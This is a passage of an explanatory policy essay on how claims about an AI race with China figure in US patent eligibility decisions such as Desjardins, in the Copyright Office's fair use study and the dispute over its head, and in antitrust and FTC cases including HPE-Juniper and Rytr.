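The question on which DeepMind won comes from guidance that Director Andrei Iancu issued in January 2019. Iancu told examiners to treat a claim as eligible if it integrates an abstract idea into a practical application. In *Sixteen Years of §101* (2026), the law professor Dennis Crouch analysed several million rejections and found that the share citing eligibility fell abruptly after the guidance, although no court had changed the law. In the units that handle finance and e-commerce, it fell from about 90% to about 50%. By Crouch's account, Iancu thought that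 the existing practice was unworkable and produced unjustified rejections. So the office had already widened eligibility far more than it has under Squires, and it did so to fix problems in administering the law.

Rejections gradually rose again from 2021. In July 2024, the USPTO issued AI-specific guidance with worked examples. An article in the National Law Review describes this guidance as stricter than earlier practice, when the office routinely accepted arguments that AI improved a computer, often because the claim included training the model. Dykema's *AI and Software Patents in 2025* treats the guidance issued under Squires as a refinement of the 2024 guidance.

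On 4 August 2025, Deputy Commissioner Charles Kim sent examiners in software fields a memo on patent eligibility (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Patent Outlook for 2026*). JD Supra's *USPTO*, which recounts a talk by Kim and other officials, describes the memo as a reminder of current law. The memo and the order to review *Desjardins* both came within about two weeks of the White House's AI Action Plan. That timing is consistent with White House influence, but the order gives no reason for the review.

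The guidance of 28 November 2025 dealt with inventorship, or whom an application may name as the inventor when AI has helped. Venable's *The § 101 Reset for 2026* (2025) reports that the USPTO rescinded large parts of its Biden-era AI guidance, now regards AI systems only as tools, and applies no separate standard to inventions made with their help. The office thus treats a chemist who gets an idea for a molecule while using an AI model much like one who gets it while using a laboratory instrument.

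In December the USPTO (2025) announced that it was adding the reasoning of *Desjardins* to its examiners' manual. It also explained how applicants can submit expert declarations as evidence that an application describes a real technical advance. Glass and Keane (2026) report in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin* that the office updated that advice on 30 April 2026 and said applicants who filed such declarations were having success.

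The board quickly began upholding fewer eligibility rejections. Borella and DeGroft counted 977 appeals in 2025 in which the board ruled on an eligibility rejection. It upheld 88.3% of these rejections in the first nine months, close to the 87% to 91% of the four previous years, but only 75.4% in the last three months. In one technology centre that handles software, the figure for those three months was 48.3%, down from between 75% and 86% in previous years. The judges also added only 5 eligibility rejections of their own in the last quarter, down from 13 in the quarter before. A separate count in *PTAB Doubles Section 101 Reversal Rate Under Director Squires* (Crouch, 2026) found that the reversal rate, usually between 8% and 12%, rose to 18% in October and 29% in November.

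A few months of data can mislead, but the timing strongly suggests that Squires is the cause. In *Ex parte Carmody*, decided in December 2025, the judges wrote that they were following "the Director's guidance" when they reversed the rejection of a business method claim, the kind examiners reject most often. The quotation comes from *PTAB Reverses 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework* by Fish & Richardson, which also represented DeepMind.

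Examiners, who decide far more cases than the board, have barely changed their practice. Crouch found only a small decline from the recent peak in the share of rejections that cite eligibility, and heard from patent lawyers that examiners were not backing down. Crouch suggests that examiners respond more to training and structured guidance, which Iancu gave them, than to precedents and speeches. But the figures end in early 2026, soon after the manual changed, so they may not yet show the effect of the new text.

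### The courts have kept to their own line

If the board rules for an applicant, nobody else can appeal. Courts usually consider eligibility years later, when a patent owner sues and the defendant argues that the patent is invalid. The Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all patent appeals, gives the office's eligibility guidance no deference, and since *Loper Bright* the office has even less reason to expect any.

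Recentive Analytics owned patents on using machine learning to produce network maps and schedules for television broadcasts and live events, and it sued Fox for infringement. A district court dismissed the case because the techniques were generic and well known (Sterne Kessler's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*). The Federal Circuit agreed in April 2025. It held that applying "generic machine learning to new data environments" is not enough for patent eligibility if the patent discloses no improvement to the models, but added that machine learning may well lead to eligible improvements (Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025)). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025 (IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025)).

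Squires's panel did not mention *Recentive*, although the board had relied on it, and Quinn Emanuel considers it unclear how courts will reconcile the two decisions. They are fairly consistent on their facts, because DeepMind claimed a better way to train a model, while Recentive claimed a new use for known training methods. The harder cases involve familiar methods adapted to one field, and the Federal Circuit has stayed strict on those.

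In July 2026 the court decided *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, a case about a deep learning system that uses photographs to assess how well an orthodontic aligner fits. Two of the claims required training on more than a thousand images of teeth. According to Glass and Keane, the judges replied that all machine learning involves training on some particular data. They also noted that dentists already measure the gap between tooth and aligner, so the claims at best made the process faster. The company argued that its system was more precise and objective than earlier methods, but the claims didn't require either quality. Morgan Lewis' *All Bark, No Bite* (2026) points out that the opinion is nonprecedential and sets no general rule against deep learning patents.

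The Federal Circuit had ruled another machine learning patent ineligible in February, in a case that Amazon won (Mealey's, *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts*, 2026). The court does not reject every patent, however. Two days after *Dental Monitoring*, it partly revived a suit against Amazon over digital picture frames, an invention unrelated to AI (Esfandiari, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*, 2026). The Supreme Court has shown no wish to step in, and on 16 November 2026 it denied two more petitions about computer-related inventions (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*, 2026).

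A company may get a patent from the USPTO that it would lose in court. Haynes Boone's *USPTO's New Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance and Best Practices* advises applicants to keep drafting with the appeal courts in mind. Even a weak patent has some value, because a small firm that can't afford to challenge it in court may pay for a licence instead.

### Who gains from easier AI patents?

Supporters of the change think that patents attract investment and reduce secrecy. Investors want assurance that rivals can't copy what they have paid for. A company that can't get a patent may hide its method, while a patent owner has to publish it, and anyone can use it once the patent expires. Foley & Lardner's *From Abstract to Applied* argues that years of rejections discouraged investment and disclosure in medical AI and may have threatened US leadership in the field. The National Security Commission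 on Artificial Intelligence had similarly linked patents to national strength in 2021.

The secrecy argument is somewhat persuasive for training methods, because they run inside a company's data centres, where competitors can't inspect them. But this also makes it hard for a patent owner to discover that a competitor is using the method, which lowers the patent's value. In DeepMind's case, several of the named inventors described a method of this kind in a scientific journal in 2017, long before the USPTO ruled on it, though the hope of a patent may have made publishing easier.

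The argument that patents support American leadership is weaker, because the United States grants patents to inventors from any country. The applicant in *Desjardins* was a British company owned by an American one. A Chinese laboratory with a better training method can also obtain a US patent and enforce it against American developers. The evidence on whether stronger patents increase innovation is also disputed.

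Critics worry that broad AI patents would block other developers. The board's original judges repeated the Supreme Court's concern that patents on the basic building blocks of technology would impede progress. DeepMind's main claim covers any machine learning model with parameters, any two different tasks, and any penalty based on importance estimated in the claimed way. If the USPTO had granted it, a hospital supplier updating a diagnostic model and a start-up teaching a robot a second job might both have needed a licence.

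Squires responds that the obviousness rule can stop such claims, as it did here. That works well inside the patent office, but less well for someone facing a lawsuit. A defendant can often raise eligibility at the start, as Fox did, before paying for expensive evidence, whereas obviousness usually requires a detailed comparison with earlier work. The main way to get that comparison outside court is inter partes review before the board, which Google had asked the USPTO to keep open.

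The USPTO has made these reviews harder to get. Manatt's *The PTAB Shake-Up One Year Later* reports that the office agreed to open 68% of requested reviews in the 2024 fiscal year, 50% in 2025 and 38% in 2026 up to June. In autumn 2025 Squires began deciding personally whether to open them. Quinn's *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges* (2026) reports that from 16 November 2026 the board's judges again decide whether a challenge is strong enough. For about a year, the director wanted obviousness to play a larger role in limiting patents while giving outsiders fewer chances to raise it. The critics have a better case against this combination than against *Desjardins* alone.

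Concern for the national economy can work against patent owners. In June 2026 Squires let Tesla's challenge to several vehicle patents go ahead, partly because Tesla manufactures in the United States (McDermott 2026, *Squires Says Tesla IPRs on Vehicle Gear Selection Control Patents Can Proceed*).

Much of the published reaction to *Desjardins* comes from law firms that represent applicants, so it probably makes the decision look more popular than it is. *USPTO Under Squires* (Partow-Navid and Michaelis, 2025) notes that people with a stake in the patent system disagree about how aggressively the office should steer the law.

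### Did anyone set safety aside?

Neither the board nor Squires's panel discussed any danger from AI. The word "protecting" in DeepMind's claim refers to a model's performance on an old task. Refusing the patent wouldn't have stopped DeepMind from using the method, because a patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from using it. The interests at risk were patent quality and competitors' freedom to build on known techniques, not safety.

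The inventorship guidance is closer to the pattern of the January 2025 order, because the patent office withdrew Biden-era guidance. But that earlier guidance covered who should be credited with an invention, and withdrawing it did not remove any test or limit on AI systems.

Patents can still affect safety indirectly. An application might describe a dangerous technique in enough detail for others to copy it, or the owner of a good method for detecting deceptive models might refuse to license it to competitors. But a patent might also persuade investors to fund the development of such a method. Section 101 would be a poor way for the USPTO to weigh these effects, because a harmless training method and a dangerous one can be equally abstract.

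## How did the US Copyright Office answer the competitiveness argument?

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office published a study of whether companies may train AI models on copyrighted works without permission. AI developers had told the White House that the country could lose its lead if they had to license everything they used. The Office concluded that some unlicensed training is probably lawful and some is not, and that America would lead best by supporting both its AI and creative industries. A day later the White House told the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, that she was fired, though the courts have so far let her keep the job.

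The Office has no power to decide whether AI training is lawful. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, advises Congress, assists courts and other agencies, and conducts studies, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. The Office can only try to persuade the judges. The dispute puts authors' income at risk and has little to do with safety.

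### What the companies wanted, and why

In OpenAI's submission to the White House, Lehane repeated his complaint about rules that bind only American companies, this time applying it to training data, and warned of "copyright arbitrage". He wrote that Chinese developers probably had all the same data already, so strict rules would do little for authors. He called fair use for AI a matter of national security as well as competitiveness. He also asked the government to follow the lawsuits over training and to weigh in "where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

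Lehane was probably right that an American licensing rule would not stop a laboratory in China from copying a novel, but authors would still gain something because American laboratories would have to pay them.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using the rise of DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before anyone had heard of the Chinese company. This suggests that they would have asked for much the same thing without a Chinese rival, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

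Developers also had a better argument, which didn't depend on China. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) quotes developers' responses to an inquiry the Office opened in August 2023. Anthropic wrote that nobody actively manages or licenses most works, so a rule that always required a licence would make them unavailable. Meta gave the example of internet reviews, whose authors a developer could never find to negotiate with. It added that a model trained only on books old enough to be out of copyright would get modern customs wrong and learn nineteenth-century prejudices. If these claims are right, even a developer willing to pay could not get some of the data it needs.

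### Publishers and studios also promise leadership

Publishers and film studios didn't dispute the goal of American dominance in AI. The Motion Picture Association (2025), whose members include Disney, Netflix and the film arm of Amazon, told the White House that it shared that goal. It argued that the country already led the world in both technology and entertainment and didn't need to give up one lead to keep the other. Strong copyright pays for the good films and books that make good training data.

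The studios also worried that a weak American rule could encourage other countries, which often look to American policy when they write their own, to take American films for their AI systems. Their association wrote that it is "only a short hop" from there to disregarding the intellectual property in AI technology itself, and it mentioned concerns that China might already be using American AI technology without permission. The Association of American Publishers made a similar point about exports. It also argued that licensing helps start-ups, because they can then compete on something other than how much data they can collect.

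CreativeFuture (2025), an advocacy group for the creative industries, was blunter about the rivalry with China, writing that abandoning property rights in order to compete "will only cede our advantage". More than 400 people in Hollywood, including the director Guillermo del Toro, signed a letter saying that AI leadership "must not come at the expense of our essential creative industries". *Hollywood creatives urge government to defend copyright laws against AI* (Currier, 2025), which quotes the letter via the Los Angeles Times, also quotes an Axios report that Google, like OpenAI, had presented its use of copyrighted material as a matter of national security.

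The studios' figures show how large the copyright industries are, but they don't measure how much of that income unlicensed training would destroy. Core copyright industries contribute over $2 trillion to the US economy, about 7.66% of it, and film and television had a $15.3 billion trade surplus in services in 2023. The argument about quality is also incomplete. A developer who wants excellent novels for training can copy existing ones. Paying for them matters mainly for future novels, since authors who can't earn a living will write fewer. That harm would take years to appear, whereas the companies were talking about a race they might lose soon.

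The studios took a more cautious position on the law than their opponents. They wrote that training is neither always lawful nor always unlawful, and they saw no need for new legislation. The publishers wanted the White House to reject what they called a "bloated" fair use defence and to denounce training on books from pirate sites.

### What the Office found

The Office received more than 10,000 comments before it wrote Part 3, its study of AI training. In a footnote, it also cited the submissions that OpenAI, Google, the studios and the publishers had made to the White House. It released a "pre-publication version" on 9 May 2025, explaining that members of Congress had asked about the study, and promised a final version "in the near future" without substantive changes.

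Developers copy works when they assemble a dataset and again when they train on it. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that several of these steps infringe copyright on their face, so the main question is whether fair use excuses them. It expected two of the four fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, to carry the most weight. The purpose factor favors uses that are "transformative", meaning that they serve a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

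The Office described three ways training can harm that market. A model may reproduce a work closely enough that people stop buying the original. It may flood the market with competing material that resembles no particular work, which the Office called dilution. Or the developer may take for free something others would pay to license. Such payments were already substantial. Press reports cited by the Office put Shutterstock's income from licensing to AI developers at $104 million in 2023, and the publisher Wiley expected $44 million from its AI deals.

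Dilution is the most contested of the three. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that it doesn't appear in the Copyright Act and that no controlling decision has clearly adopted it. If courts accepted it, it could weaken fair use defences considerably, because a developer would be liable for competition from works that don't copy anyone's sentences.

The third kind of harm offers a partial answer to Meta's example of the internet reviews. The Office wrote that unlicensed copying will count against the developer where licences are available, but that where barriers to licensing are insurmountable, there is no functioning market to harm and this factor may favour fair use. A developer would therefore have a weak case for copying a record company's catalogue without paying and a much stronger one for copying a million anonymous reviews, and neither case would depend on competition with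 China.

Some courts also consider public benefits when they assess market harm, and national leadership could have counted as one. OpenAI had pointed to advances in medicine and agriculture, while news publishers replied that unlicensed copying might leave them unable to keep producing news. The Office saw "strong claims to public benefits on both sides". But it followed the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Google v. Oracle* and asked whether the benefits were related to copyright's purpose, the creation of new expression. It could not conclude that unlicensed training offered "copyright-related benefits that would change the fair use balance", apart from those it had already counted.

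By that test, helping people compose more songs is a relevant benefit of a model, but keeping American drone software ahead of China's is not, even if the country values that lead. The Supreme Court had similarly treated diplomacy as irrelevant to the statutory question in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

The Office also did not think that concerns about competition between companies changed the fair use analysis. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that requiring licences would favour the largest technology companies, because only they could afford them. Ed Newton-Rex, another commenter, replied that a small developer could offer rightsholders a share of revenue and pay nothing up front. The Office accepted that licensing will always be easier for richer companies, but left wider competition problems to antitrust law and the agencies that enforce it.

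In support, it cited a 1990 article by Judge Pierre Leval, who called such considerations "false factors". Leval thought they might affect the remedy but not whether a use is fair. The same reasoning could apply to national leadership. A judge who rejected a fair use defence might still consider the harm to the country when choosing between making a company pay damages and ordering it to withdraw a model.

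### A smaller argument about leadership

In its conclusion, the Office described analysis and research as "the types of uses that are critical to international competitiveness" and said their results were unlikely to substitute for the expressive works in the training data. But it wrote that a developer goes beyond the established limits of fair use by copying vast numbers of works to make commercial material that competes with them, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally.

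The Office's answer accepts that competitiveness matters but greatly limits what it can justify. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to find patterns in published chemistry, and a company trains one to produce thrillers on demand. The chemistry model may well help the country compete, and it would not reduce sales of thrillers. The thriller model competes directly with the writers whose books it was trained on, and the Office saw no national need that would excuse this. A developer who argues that national leadership requires free training data would have to explain which use of the model the country needs.

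The weakness of this solution is that the leading AI companies train one general model for both chemistry and thrillers, so a court that objected to the thrillers could also deprive the country of the chemistry. The Office had a partial answer, since it thought fairness would also depend on how well a company controls what its model produces. Filters can block passages that closely match a particular book, but they help much less against dilution, because an original thriller is what the customer asked for.

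The Office also cited no evidence for its statement about which uses are critical. A company could reply that consumer products earn the money that pays for research. The Office concluded that American leadership "would best be furthered by supporting both of these world-class industries". That is close to what the studios had told the White House, and it is no better supported than Lehane's prediction that the race would be over.

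The Office reported that Chinese law on training was unsettled. China's copyright statute has no express exception for training, and a court in Hangzhou had already held an AI platform liable when users uploaded protected images and generated infringing copies. No Chinese court seemed to have ruled on a claim against the developer of a large general model for its training. Chinese developers may still not pay for their data, and Lehane's point was about what they would do in practice. But American companies can't assume that Chinese law gives their rivals free access to copyrighted work.

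For uses that aren't fair, the Office recommended letting the market for licences grow without government intervention. If the market fails for some types of work, Congress could consider extended collective licensing, in which an organization licenses a whole category of works at once, except those whose owners opt out. Developers could therefore still get much of the data they wanted by paying for it.

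### The attempt to remove the Register

The day before the Office released Part 3, Trump fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, who had appointed Perlmutter in 2020. On 10 May the White House personnel office emailed Perlmutter to dismiss her "effective immediately". Trump later named Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian, and Perlmutter sued.

Trump allegedly wanted to remove Perlmutter because of the report. Howe, in *Supreme Court defers decision*, writes only that he "allegedly disagreed" with its recommendations. The timing makes that motive plausible, but Trump had begun replacing the Library's leadership before the report came out, so the White House might have dismissed her anyway. The courts have not settled why the White House acted, and may never need to, because the legal dispute is about who has the power to remove a Register.

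Perlmutter argues that Congress did not set up the Library as an "Executive agency", according to Howe's *Federal official challenges Trump administration's power to fire her*. If she is right, Trump had no power to make Blanche the Library's acting head, and Blanche had no power to fire her. The administration replies that the Register belongs to the executive branch because she does executive work when she issues regulations and decides applications to register copyrights. It also argues that a court can award a wrongly dismissed Register back pay but cannot reinstate her.

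A federal district judge refused to put Perlmutter back in office while the case continued. The appeals court in Washington voted two to one to order the administration to let her work, and the full appeals court left that order in place. In October 2025 the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend the appeals court's order. The justices waited until they had decided *Trump v. Slaughter* and the related case about the Federal Reserve, then refused the request on 30 June 2026. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* reports that the justices' order stated it was "not a ruling on the merits". Perlmutter can keep working for now, but she could still lose the case.

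Congress may change the Register's job in the meantime. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, by voice vote. The bill would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office, transfer several powers to the Register, and have the president appoint the Register with the Senate's approval. Writing on Techdirt, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the Senate to reject the bill, arguing that it would make an influential office much more political. He also complained that the Office had never been a neutral adviser on copyright, and he did not defend Perlmutter's record.

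Mullin's description of H.R. 6028 does not mention national leadership, and the bill would not change the fair use test. But it would give the president a direct say in choosing the Register, who advises Congress on copyright and would write the next study. A president who believed that licensing would make the US lose the AI race could choose a Register who agreed.

### The White House takes OpenAI's side

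The administration set out its own view in a National Policy Framework published on 20 March 2026. According to IPO's *White House AI Policy Framework Says AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the administration considers training on copyrighted works lawful but wants the courts to resolve the question. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways From The White House's Framework For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework presented its legislative proposals as a way to win "the AI race". But the White House did not ask Congress to declare all training fair use, which would have been the quickest way to give the companies what they wanted. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement on White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the studios were pleased the framework at least acknowledged the disagreement.

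In September the administration went further and backed OpenAI in its dispute with the New York Times. Lehane had asked for this kind of intervention eighteen months earlier, though that doesn't show that his request prompted it. The Justice Department argued that a mistaken view of fair use would "thwart such creative and scientific progress while hindering American prosperity and economic mobility", as quoted in MediaPost's *Trump Admin To Court* (2026). According to the headline of *La Maison Blanche se range du côté d'OpenAI au sujet de l'entraînement*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, the White House calls the training at issue indispensable for keeping the world lead in AI.

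The Justice Department's first reason is legally stronger because the Copyright Office would count an increase in creative work as a benefit, whereas general prosperity is much harder to connect to copyright's purpose. How far the Department and the Office disagree is also less clear than the headlines suggest. *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Fight* (Katz, 2026) reports the government's position that training "can be fair use", which the Office had already said. They differ mainly on how often training is fair use and how much the harm to authors should count.

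### What the courts have done with it

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025, a few weeks after the Office released its study. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training models on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta largely because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on the facts before the court.

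Meta won in *Kadrey*, but Judge Vince Chhabria took dilution seriously and called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He reasoned that if the companies needed the books as badly as they said, they would find a way to pay for them. He was answering a claim about AI development in general, not about China, but the claim that copyright would end the AI race with China depends on the same premise, that developers could not or would not pay.

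Neither the Office's study nor the leadership argument has settled the question. The study was still a pre-publication version in early July 2026, fourteen months after the Office promised to publish a final version soon. Lowenstein Sandler thought Perlmutter's victory in the Supreme Court might lead to formal publication, which could make the study more persuasive to judges, though it still would not bind them. At the end of October, EconoTimes was still referring to the May 2025 version.

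The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI has asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief in October urging him to refuse. It argued that training serves no transformative purpose, that a robust market for licences already exists, and that OpenAI was wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology industry trade group CCIA, takes the opposite view of the law and calls the litigation the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question.

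Congress could act before the appeals are over. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reported in late November that the question remained unsettled and that growing concern in both parties might prompt lawmakers to clarify the rules. At a Senate hearing in July 2025, the lawyer Maxwell Pritt accused AI companies of the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in the nation's history. Members of Congress, unlike a judge applying the four factors, are free to decide whether keeping a lead over China matters more than authors' licence fees.

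## How has the AI race entered US antitrust and consumer protection?

The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division both enforce US antitrust law. Both have heard the argument that an American technology company deserves easier treatment because the country needs it to stay ahead of China. In 2019, two parts of the government took opposing sides over that argument in a case about mobile phone chips.

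### The Qualcomm case

Qualcomm sells modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns many patents on the technology. In January 2017 the FTC sued the company for refusing to sell chips to phone makers unless they also bought a patent licence, and for refusing to license its patents to rival chipmakers. Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC in May 2019. She ordered Qualcomm to stop both practices and renegotiate its existing licences.

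The Justice Department then sided with Qualcomm and asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to suspend Koh's order. It supplied statements from officials at the Defense and Energy Departments, who argued that the order would reduce Qualcomm's licence income and the research it paid for. They said the United States would then lose influence over 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, to Chinese companies such as Huawei.

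In August 2019 the Ninth Circuit suspended the main parts of the order, noting that the government was divided over the public interest. A year later it overturned Koh's ruling altogether, on ordinary antitrust grounds. It held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its rivals and that the FTC had not shown harm to competition in the chip markets themselves.

A court deciding whether to suspend an order during an appeal has to consider the public interest, so the court could weigh leadership in 5G in 2019. In 2020, the court was deciding whether Qualcomm had broken the law, and 5G leadership had no such role in that decision. The FTC would probably have lost the appeal even if nobody had mentioned China, but the suspension spared Qualcomm a year of complying with the order.

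### Does a country need national champions?

A national champion is a large domestic company that a government protects because it competes with foreign rivals. Supporters argue that only a very large company can pay the upfront cost of designing a new generation of chips or training a leading AI model, and that Chinese competitors such as Huawei are large and have state support. In their view, if antitrust agencies break up the American company or stop it from buying a competitor, it may not have enough money to keep up.

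Opponents think the US lead in AI comes from competition at home. They argue that a company has to keep inventing when it might lose customers, and that a safe home market lets it raise prices without improving its products. A country with a single champion also depends on that company's judgement. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, cited Boeing as a warning, since a 1997 merger left it the only American maker of large airliners.

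Either side could be right, depending on the market. The case for a national champion is strongest where the country can support only one company of the necessary size. Several American companies can already afford to train leading AI models, which weakens the case for protecting any one of them, though rising costs could change that.

The law has mostly favoured competition. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition in any market. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), two banks argued that merging would help them compete with the larger banks of New York. The Supreme Court refused to let gains in one market make up for lost competition in another. A company that says it needs to grow to beat Huawei abroad is making much the same argument on a larger scale. That argument would probably fail in court, so the company has good reason to make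 it to officials before a trial.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise buys Juniper

In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for about $14 billion. Both companies sell wireless networks to large organizations such as universities and hospitals. Juniper's main attraction was software that uses AI to find faults in a network, which it gained by buying the start-up Mist Systems in 2019. The Justice Department sued to block the merger on 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump took office.

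According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), Cisco had about 48% of the US market in 2024, HPE 15% to 17% and Juniper 7% to 9%. Antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding the squares of all the companies' market shares. If HPE had 16% and Juniper 8%, they would contribute 256 and 64 points separately but 576 as one company, so the merger would add 256 points to a market already above 3,000. Under their guidelines, the agencies presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800.

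HPE and Juniper told the Justice Department that national security was a reason to settle, according to *HPE, Juniper told DOJ national security interests supported settlement* (Fortes, 2025). The concern was Huawei, which sells similar equipment in other countries. Axios reported in July 2025 that a senior national security official considered the settlement critical to countering Huawei and China.

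Federal law bars Huawei from this business in the United States as a potential security threat. The Department of Justice cited the ban to explain why American customers have fewer suppliers than customers abroad. The ban therefore makes each remaining supplier more important in the United States, even if a merged HPE would compete better with Huawei elsewhere.

### How the settlement came about

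Much of the evidence about the settlement comes from twelve states and the District of Columbia, which joined the case and questioned the participants. The *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), by Judge P. Casey Pitts of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out what they learned.

HPE had hired three well-connected advisers in January 2025. One of them, Arthur Schwartz, focused on the security agencies. On 21 May he and John Schultz, HPE's chief operating and legal officer, met the deputy director of the CIA and an under secretary of defense. HPE also offered the Justice Department an "Invest in America" plan that promised more than $70 billion of investment over five years.

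The Antitrust Division insisted on a much larger concession, the sale of Juniper's entire campus and branch networking business. At a meeting on 5 June, the division's head, Gail Slater, disagreed with HPE's claim that creating national champions would advance national security, her deputy, Roger Alford, testified. HPE then appealed to Slater's superiors. It later told the court it had been concerned that the division "was not taking the national security benefits of the transaction seriously". Chad Mizelle, the attorney general's chief of staff, discussed national security with HPE on 18 June. On 27 June, the department and the companies filed a settlement that another senior official, Stanley Woodward, had negotiated.

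HPE kept Juniper but agreed to sell Instant On, a product line for smaller businesses that the states' expert estimated had about 0.1% of the market, and to license the source code of Juniper's AI software to a competitor. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which campaigns for stricter antitrust enforcement, pointed out that nobody on the Antitrust Division's staff had signed the settlement. It also argued that the merger could harm national security by concentrating the supply of technology among fewer companies.

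In July 2025 the department fired Alford and another of Slater's deputies, William Rinner, for what it called insubordination. Alford testified that he was later told the dismissals were punishment for objecting to the settlement. Slater resigned in February 2026.

It is unclear how much the national security argument contributed to the settlement. Alford blamed politically connected lobbyists, but they were often the same people making that argument. The department also risked losing in court, an ordinary reason to settle. The merged company's share would have been about 27%, below the 30% at which courts generally presume that a merger is illegal, and the division's staff may have recommended against suing.

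The evidence about Juniper supports the competition theory. After buying Mist, Juniper increased its share of the North American market from 1.7% in 2019 to 10.7% in 2024. HPE responded with "Project Gravity", a multiyear effort to improve its own AI, and a sales campaign called "Beat Mist". Juniper, the smaller of the two American companies, had pushed HPE to build better AI, and the merger ended their rivalry. HPE replied that the merger would help it compete with Cisco, which is also American.

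### What the judge made of national security

Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a judge must find that the settlement of a government antitrust suit is in the public interest before approving it. Pitts approved this one on 12 August 2026 without giving the national security argument any weight. He mentioned the argument when describing the negotiations and ruled that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with security officials. But his analysis of the public interest was about competition and the risk of losing at trial. He found the "Invest in America" plan irrelevant because it had no connection to the market for wireless networks.

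Pitts had little doubt that the merger might lessen competition, and he thought the concessions would be of limited help. But he had no power to block the merger in this proceeding. If he rejected the settlement, the department might go to trial and lose, or drop the case, and HPE would then keep Juniper without any conditions. He noted that the states could still bring their own suit.

So the national security argument did not have to persuade a judge, and if it mattered, it was to the few officials who controlled the government's lawsuit. Pitts wrote that without the states, the public would never have known that the department's leaders had overridden the Antitrust Division's staff. The settlement reduced competition among suppliers, but the department had not been considering any safety risk from Juniper's AI.

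### Google keeps its AI investments

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its investments in AI companies that might compete with search, including its stake in Anthropic. The department withdrew the proposal in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of new AI investments. It said it had seen evidence that a ban could have unintended consequences in the fast-changing AI field. Anthropic had warned the court that losing Google's investment would hurt its ability to compete with larger developers.

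The department's stated reason concerned the AI market and did not mention China. An AI developer that loses a rich investor may become a weaker competitor, which is an ordinary antitrust concern. Google did cite the race with China when it opposed the department's other demands shortly before the April 2025 remedies trial. The department still asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but Mehta refused to order the sale that September. Officials may have been thinking about American leadership when they dropped the demand about AI investments, but their stated reason is enough to explain the change.

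### The Rytr case

The FTC has linked its consumer protection work to the AI race much more openly. Rytr sells a writing assistant that can generate 43 kinds of text, such as emails, blog posts and product descriptions. From April 2021 these included "Testimonial & Review", which wrote a customer review after a user entered a few words and chose a tone. In an example from the FTC's *Complaint*, a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the software wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet now had a shinier coat and shed less.

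In September 2024 the FTC, then under Khan, accused Rytr of breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act by giving customers the means to deceive people and by offering a service that was unfair because it was likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another over 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

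Two Republican commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the FTC had not identified any published review written with Rytr. He argued that an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft, and that the FTC's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and word processors. He accepted that a supplier breaks the law if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive people, but wrote that the FTC had not alleged this about Rytr.

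In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), Holyoak added that the FTC had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, a draft review that mentions shedding might remind a dog owner that the shampoo had made it worse, and the owner could then correct the review. She also thought a complete ban on the service went too far because the service itself was neutral.

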